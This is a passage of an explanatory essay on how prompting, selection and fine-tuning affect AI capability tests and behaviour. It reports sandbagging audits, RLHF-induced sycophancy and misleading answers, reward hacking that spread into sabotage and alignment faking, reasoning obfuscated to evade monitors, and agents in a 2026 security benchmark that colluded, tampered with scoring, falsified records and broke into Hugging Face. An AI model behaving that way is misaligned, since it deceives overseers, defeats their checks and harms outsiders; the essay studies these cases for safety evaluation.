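In all these experiments, the researchers knew that the model was hiding something, but a real tester doesn't know whether a model is hiding anything. If its score rises after fine-tuning, the model could just have learned something new. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether auditors could tell the difference.

A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging. The sandbagging models were Cedar and Oak. Cedar, which had 70 billion parameters, imitated an 8-billion-parameter model on almost every task unless the prompt contained a password. Oak underperformed only on computer-security puzzles. The other three models weren't sandbagging, but two had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched language in the middle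 of its reasoning. Yew was a small model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked much larger than it was.

The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts, and look for signs of deception in the activations. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models. The table shows how likely the team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

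| Model | Was it sandbagging? | Estimate without training | Estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on security puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

Without training the models, the blue team judged only Oak correctly. It accused all three innocent models and concluded that only Cedar, which was sandbagging, was safe to deploy. Training the models corrected its verdicts on Cedar and Maple but led it to wrongly clear Oak, leaving it with two right out of five. The percentages are probably too extreme, because the rules counted a sandbagger as caught only if the team was at least 90% confident.

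Prompting misled the blue team most. The team tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses, expecting sandbagging models to improve more than innocent ones. But innocent models often improved as much or more, and different ones responded to different prompts. Cedar made the same sorts of mistakes as a model that really was weak, so reading its answers didn't help either. Yew, which really was weak, looked suspicious because the blue team expected a model of its apparent size to do better.

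The activation measurements correctly pointed to Cedar on many tasks, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on them. The measurements also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, as the red team had hoped.

Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the task restored performance much better. It raised Cedar's scores above those it got with the password. The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak's security puzzles, but when the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

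Yet the password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so most of the gain came from something other than removing the planted underperformance. A tester therefore can't tell from the size of a gain how much ability a model was hiding. Models with no planted underperformance also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and one demonstration of noughts and crosses brought most models close to a perfect score. The opponent always played the same way, so the models only had to repeat the moves in the demonstration.

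Restoring a model's performance may therefore be easier than proving that it was sandbagging. To measure what a model can do, a tester doesn't need to know whether a gain comes from removing sandbagging or from ordinary improvement. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging. They still want better ways to detect it, because deliberate underperformance suggests problems beyond a single inaccurate test score.

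The demonstrations had to match the task, except with Cedar, which was sandbagging on everything. Training Cedar on one science question also raised its scores on security puzzles and noughts and crosses. Training Oak on other tasks did not raise its security score, which is why the blue team cleared it. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't help, although it had worked in some earlier studies. These findings are less encouraging than those of Greenblatt and colleagues, whose locked models often recovered in areas without any demonstrations.

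The audit had ten models, including five from a practice round, and only one blue team, so it can't give reliable rates of detection or false alarms. Both sandbagging models in the main game came from the same original model, and every task had clear right answers. Open-ended work such as research may have no ideal demonstration to copy. A model that reasons its way to underperforming might reveal this in its written reasoning, or resist the tester's efforts in ways that Cedar and Oak did not.

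### When a test score is an upper bound

A score after fine-tuning is still only a lower bound on what a model can do, unless the tester has reasons to think that fine-tuning drew out the model's full capability. Redwood Research describes what those reasons would need to be.

The easier case is misuse by people, where a team of testers takes the place of the attackers. If the team has more skill, time and computing power than the likely attackers, its results are a reasonable upper limit on what those attackers could achieve. Redwood Research gives the example of a hundred full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who work alone.

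The harder case is a model that might itself behave differently after release. If the developer only prompts the model, Redwood Research suggests using a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow all instructions, including harmful ones. This training should remove underperformance that also shows up in ordinary tasks. It wouldn't remove sandbagging limited to a few important tests, so the developer needs separate evidence that such sandbagging is unlikely. An unusual pattern of strengths and weaknesses may be a sign of sandbagging, although Cedar avoided this pattern by copying a real model.

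If the developer fine-tunes the model for the dangerous task, the argument has three conditions:

- A model that would underperform in the test would also underperform on the training tasks.
- The training signal penalises underperformance.
- Training then removes it.

The experiments above show how each condition can fail. The first condition failed for Oak when the blue team trained it on tasks where it wasn't sandbagging. Redwood Research gives a similar example with five dangerous tasks for training and five others for testing. If the model underperforms only when asked to collude with another AI, and that task is used for testing, the training will never correct the underperformance.

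The demonstrations from Llama 7B didn't meet the second condition. A model that imitates a mediocre answer gets full credit, even if it could have written a much better one. The same would happen with RLHF if human raters couldn't tell a model's best work from its second best. This problem gets worse as models improve. It may also arise earlier, because a model's best strategy can be very different from what a person would demonstrate. Redwood Research mentions, for example, AI agents that check their score about eight times as often as human experts on the same tasks.

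RL on the weakest locked models did not meet the third condition, because the reward signal was correct but the models almost never produced an answer that it could reward. Demonstrations could also fail to meet this condition if they are so expensive that the developer can afford only a few. Greenblatt and colleagues found that a few were often enough, but their models had already practised the locked abilities on the same tasks.

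Redwood Research recommends testing the elicitation method on models with planted abilities, preferably of several kinds. But researchers can plant only abilities they already know how to bring out, so these tests cannot show whether a method would find an ability that nobody has seen the model use. Developers should therefore leave a margin between the test score and the level considered dangerous.

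### Worst-case fine-tuning before release

A developer who keeps a model's weights on secure servers can repeat the tests whenever somebody finds a better elicitation method. Retesting isn't enough for a developer who publishes the weights, because nobody can recall the copies. Publishing also makes it harder to find testers who can stand in for the attackers. Redwood Research notes that a developer probably can't match the whole machine-learning research community, which will keep improving its methods after release.

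OpenAI tried to deal with this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled attacker with good RL software and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. They then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's most effective RL methods.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model's general abilities stayed about the same. They then trained it further on biology with a web browser, and separately on computer-security puzzles. Most of their biology tests used harmless tasks, such as finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, as substitutes for dangerous ones.

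OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, sets a "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already placed its o3 model below this level. The specially trained gpt-oss did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests, worse on the others, and worse on computer security. In biology tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, the two did about the same on average. The version of o3 in these comparisons no longer refused requests, but Wallace and colleagues don't describe giving it the extra biology training that gpt-oss received. This makes it more reassuring that gpt-oss did not clearly beat o3.

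Further results suggest the researchers hadn't missed an easy improvement. A majority vote over many answers didn't raise the biology scores on the two tests where they tried it. In computer security, they briefly tried fine-tuning on demonstrations and adding agent software, and neither helped much. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field. The results contributed to the decision to release the model.

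OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to what people could already do with other open models. On most of the biology tests, another open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before its special training. The specially trained version generally scored higher than the other open models, but the researchers hadn't given those models the same training, so the comparison probably overstates the added danger.

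These tests can't rule out that newer methods would draw out more capability, and they depend on how well scores on written biology questions predict real help in a laboratory. Still, they are much more informative than a refusal rate. Wallace and colleagues criticise developers of earlier open models for mainly reporting how often those models refused, since an attacker can remove the refusals.

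Greenblatt and colleagues noted in 2024 that major AI companies planned to use fine-tuning in their tests for dangerous abilities. For open models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) goes further and calls testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before release. It also recommends that auditors have full access to the weights and consider other changes people might make, such as merging two models or training a new model on the original's outputs, which means a developer has to assess a range of possible later versions.

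*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says that worst-case assessments of open models must cover malicious fine-tuning, but that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously. A rule that requires fine-tuning therefore doesn't establish how much is enough. One developer could comply with a day of training on a few examples and another with a large RL run, and they could get very different results.

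A developer who publishes a model's weights has more reason to limit its latent dangerous abilities, because others can undo its refusals. One way is to leave dangerous material out of the pretraining data. The Singapore document reports a study in which removing text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to later learning dangerous biological abilities as methods applied after pretraining did. OpenAI roughly halved several of gpt-oss's biology datasets and filtered out harmful content, but this milder approach seems to have done less, since the model did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

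### Eliciting for a test and eliciting for use

In a safety test, stronger elicitation is usually safer, because it gives the developer a better idea of the worst that could happen. A developer who overestimates what the model can do may take unnecessary precautions or delay a useful product, but one who underestimates it may release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. The more serious the possible harm, the more sense it makes to risk overestimating the model.

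The same training can make a released model more dangerous. If OpenAI had released the copy of gpt-oss that it trained on biology, attackers would not have needed to do that training themselves. Shlegeris's argument is consistent with this, because it concerns a developer who uses better elicitation to get by with a smaller model. In a test, the developer examines a model that already exists and can bring out more of its ability without deploying the result.

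A developer can therefore test with the strongest method available and deploy with a weaker one. In the earlier numerical example, the prompted model had a latent maximum of 116.7, the RLHF model had a maximum of 100, and anything above 105 was dangerous. Testing the products themselves would give 70 for both. Testing with fine-tuning that brought out 95% of each model's latent ability would give about 111 for the first and 95 for the second. The developer could then reject the first model, or at least guard it more carefully. The test would also reveal unused capability, which Christiano saw as a cost of avoiding RLHF, although people outside the company would learn of it only if the developer published the results.

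More training doesn't always make a test better, because at some point it teaches the model something new. Redwood Research remarks that even GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, could probably be trained to misbehave whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt. Testers would learn little from that about what the model might have done on its own. A tester checking whether a model is hiding an ability should therefore use as little training as possible, which is why the blue team used a single demonstration. Newly taught abilities also count when the tester wants to know what an attacker could do with the weights, because the attacker can teach them too.

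Strong tests leave the developer with a copy of the model that doesn't refuse and is better than the original at something dangerous, so the developer has to protect that copy from theft. OpenAI kept the weights of its specially trained models private and published only a general description of the training.

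## What trained and deployed models have been observed to do

A capability test measures what a model can do, not how it tends to behave in use. Shlegeris's argument depends on both capability and behavior, because a smaller model isn't safer if the training that made it capable enough also made it more inclined to deceive people or ignore their instructions. Unlike prompting and selection, training changes the weights, so it can affect how the model responds to every later prompt.

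### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek people's approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a user's mistake. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user questioned its answers. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 fell by up to 27%.

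All five assistants had learned from human feedback. To investigate whether that feedback could have made them sycophantic, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive, and the researchers used these labels in a statistical model to predict people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the most predictive features. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful responses.

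The researchers then tried both selection and RL with the same scorer, the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 made the answers less likely to shift towards a user's stated belief or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's RL training, however, the model became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to give flattering feedback on arguments that the user liked.

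On the poems, selection and training pushed behaviour in opposite directions. This fits the view that training can change a model in ways that selection doesn't, but the comparison is loose. The two methods started from different models, and RL used its own mix of prompts. Choosing from 32 answers moves the outputs by at most about 2.5 nats, and RL may have moved them much further. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before RL, so earlier training probably contributed too.

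*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats RLHF and best-of-n as two ways of optimising the same learned reward. Both can increase sycophancy. Suppose 30% of a model's answers endorse a user's mistake, and the reward model scores each of these 0.5 and each truthful answer 0. Ideal RLHF with β = 1 raises the sycophantic share to 41%, and β = 0.25 raises it to 76%. Choosing the best of four answers also gives 76%, because a sycophantic answer wins unless all four are truthful. If the truthful answers scored higher, both methods would reduce sycophancy. Whether sycophancy rises or falls therefore depends on the reward model and on the answers the starting model tends to write.

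Later work suggests that human preferences are a weaker cause of sycophancy than they seemed in 2023. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines three sets of human comparisons using a grader that considers whether the user's claim was valid. On average, people preferred somewhat more validating responses, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate. The paper concludes that preference data can encourage agreement in some cases, depending on the topic and how the data were collected, but don't uniformly teach flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which scores both supervised fine-tuning and preference data for sycophancy, takes a similar position in its title.

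### Convincing people of wrong answers

A more worrying possibility is that RLHF teaches a model to make its mistakes harder to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two 7-billion-parameter models. One read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve difficult problems. The researchers trained each model on examples, then used PPO to train it further on an imperfect reward.

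For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

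Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after RL without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 people had three minutes per question. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RL.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
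|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

People approved of the models' answers more often in all three cases, although the answers were hardly more correct. On the reading task, both versions of the model made up evidence, but the trained version's evidence was more convincing and its arguments were more consistent. The trained programming model wrote less readable code, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easy to find.

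These results match davidad's fear that RLHF makes outputs look good without making them better. But when Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The problem therefore came largely from optimising a flawed reward.

Selecting outputs with the same flawed rewards might also have favoured convincing mistakes, but Wen and colleagues didn't test this. At least in programming, there would have been fewer such mistakes to select, because the starting model's faulty programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote.

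The models were small and the evaluators had little time, but the training was ordinary and nobody designed the rewards to encourage deception. Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activations. The detector had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write such code, but it did little better than chance on the models trained with RLHF.

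### When cheating spreads

Automatic rewards can also teach a model to cheat, and the damage may extend beyond the task. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with RL on tasks from Anthropic's own training that allowed such cheating. One trick was to end the program early with a success signal, so that the tests never ran.

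The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to the training tasks, in ways that no reward had directly encouraged. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. It cooperated with malicious users and sometimes reasoned about pretending to be aligned.

RLHF only partly removed the model's misalignment. After training on ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks. This supports Shlegeris's own concern that training on evaluations can produce a model that only looks aligned. RLHF on more varied prompts worked better, as did preventing the cheating.

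When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75–90%. This is probably because cheating against instructions teaches the model that it is the kind of system that breaks rules, while cheating with permission doesn't. The rewards and the amount of cheating were similar in both cases, so neither is enough to predict how training will affect a model's wider behaviour.

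The experiment shows that RL can make a model's dispositions worse, but not how often it does so in practice, because the researchers picked tasks they knew were vulnerable and told the model about the tricks in advance.

Training can also improve dispositions. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety evaluation organisation, trained two reasoning models to consider rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Some serious failures remained, and the models may have behaved better partly because they had become better at recognising tests.

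### Pressure on visible reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers can monitor this text for signs of bad intentions, but only if training doesn't teach the model to leave those signs out.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a reasoning model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during RL and often wrote openly that it planned to do so. A weaker model, GPT-4o, monitored it and caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions.

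Baker and colleagues then reduced the model's reward when the monitor caught it reasoning about cheating. This prevented some of the cheating, but the model also learned to cheat without revealing its intentions in its reasoning, so the monitor could no longer catch it. They recommended that developers avoid putting strong training pressure directly on a model's reasoning, even if this means accepting a model that behaves somewhat worse.

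RL can make models less able to control their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study that told models to reason in particular ways, such as avoiding the word "chromosome" while reasoning about a genetics question. RL with verifiable rewards reduced this ability more than tenfold during training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. OpenAI considered this encouraging, since a model that can't control its reasoning on request probably can't easily disguise it from a monitor.

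That reassurance weakened in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its reasoning is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught and sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid coded messages in ordinary-looking text.

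Most of these findings come from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show Astra's capabilities more than its inclinations. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. But if the flags depended partly on what the models wrote in their reasoning, some of that improvement could come from Astra revealing less there.

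The change could be due to Astra's training, its design, or both. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses a looped design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so lets the model do more of its thinking without writing it down. Several safety experts worried less about Astra's reasoning than about other companies copying the design and taking it further. Without a version of Astra that differs only in its training or only in its design, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

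OpenAI published guidelines for RL training on September 29 that largely agree with the lesson from Baker and colleagues. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning under these guidelines, so that training gives the model no reason to disguise it. The guidelines also tell developers to avoid rewarding successful cheating and to track whether models recognise tests. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that the company measures how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour during training and before deployment.

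Hiding a model's reasoning from graders removes the direct training pressure on that reasoning, but grading may still affect it indirectly. If graders reward answers that conceal a mistake, the model may learn to conceal things more generally, including in its reasoning.

### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of misbehaviour by AI agents began as a test of hacking ability. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a secret string. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but they found a way to leave messages in a shared store of software packages. Many then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

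OpenAI let two METR staff members and a Redwood Research employee examine what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

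The ExploitGym researchers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score, and within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They could have submitted these flags and passed, because OpenAI hadn't included a check on how agents got them. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a scorer to check their records for this.

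The agents spent most of their joint effort trying to defeat this imaginary check. They tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, tamper with the scoring, and falsify the records of their own actions. They broke into Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. METR thinks this mattered more to them than stealing solutions, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solutions. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks. Of 533 agents that had been active on the message board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

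At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in falsifying their records, and about 7% faked the result of at least one action, apparently in small trials. In the cases METR saw, the aim was to fool the automated scorer, not human overseers. The agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, although a scorer with full access could have read that too. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that RL may have taught them to disregard whether scorers read their reasoning, or that they had learned that OpenAI tries not to train on it. They may instead have simply picked up the idea from the ExploitGym paper.

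This intense interest in the scorer is what one would expect if RL had taught the models to pursue high scores by any means. It resembles the cheating in the Anthropic experiment, but on a far larger scale and without anyone trying to produce it. It is therefore important evidence that highly trained models can put a score ahead of their instructions, even when this harms outsiders.

However, the incident doesn't show that RLHF, or any other kind of training, caused the behaviour. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose during training, and OpenAI withheld some details of how it had trained the internal model. Nobody ran the same test on a version of the model with less RL. An OpenAI researcher said that the agents had learned to collaborate in some of their training, which might explain why they joined in so readily. They also had a reason to cheat, because they faced impossible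 tasks, and they could cooperate through the shared store. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether such misbehaviour can be traced to specific RL runs.

The records were so long that METR's investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though it was one of the models involved. They expect that some errors remain in their account.

The incident also suggests that a smaller model is not necessarily safer. METR believes that the agents together achieved things that one agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even with much more time. For example, some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. The danger depended on the number of copies running and whether they could communicate, as well as on each copy's ability. A developer who saves computing power by using a smaller model could use it to run more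 copies.

### Prompting in use

Prompts have practical safety advantages over training. Anyone can read the instructions and change them in minutes, and a mistake in one product's prompt doesn't affect other products using the same model. Prompts can also improve the scorer in a selection system. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful responses to the conversation given to the Claude 2 reward model, it chose less sycophantic responses.

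But a prompt can't guarantee how a model will behave, because later input may override it. A web page or an email can contain instructions, and a model may follow those instead of its user's. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Something similar may have happened in the Hugging Face incident. Agents were originally told to use only the intended vulnerability, but METR thinks those that reached the message board may have taken requests and assignments from other agents as instructions.

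Training can make a model more resistant to such input. OpenAI says new training techniques made it harder to jailbreak Astra, meaning to get around its safety rules with a specially designed prompt. It also reports that Astra resists prompt injection significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer who avoids training to preserve a model's original dispositions would give up this protection.

Those original dispositions aren't always good either, and a model can behave badly without further training. Sharma and colleagues needed only a prompt to make a model argue for users' misconceptions, and OpenAI's testers got Astra to evade monitors by telling it to. A person can usually find the cause of prompted misbehaviour in the input. But if training has changed the weights, the same behaviour may appear in response to a harmless request, as it did in the Anthropic experiment.

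### Selection in use

Output selection can't introduce new bad behavior into a model, because it doesn't change the weights. Developers can also inspect the rejected outputs. If five of 32 draft programs contain attempts to cheat on their tests, the developer learns that the model sometimes produces such code, even when the user receives a program without it. The developer can also rescore the stored drafts with a better scorer, without retraining the model. Developers who use RL can save the outputs from training too, but the finished model may behave differently from the versions that wrote them.

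Because selection takes more computing power per query than RLHF, a popular service might reserve it for its riskiest requests.

Selection also reproduces the scorer's mistakes. Sharma and colleagues collected common misconceptions and drew 4,096 responses to each from a model they had prompted to agree with the user. For the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model chose a sycophantic response about 75% of the time. A perfect scorer would have done so about 25% of the time, because in those cases none of the 4,096 responses was truthful. So in about half of the cases, the reward model chose a sycophantic response even though the model had written at least one truthful one. Repeated sampling also helps people who want harmful outputs, because a model that usually refuses may comply on one attempt out of many.

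Selection is harder to use safely when a model acts on the world, because a developer can't discard an action the agent has already taken, such as sending an email. The scorer has to judge each action before the agent carries it out, and it can miss a harmful plan whose steps each look harmless. Alternatively, the developer can let the agent finish several attempts in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside, and then choose among them. That is only as safe as the sandbox, and OpenAI's agents were in sandboxes when they attacked Hugging Face.
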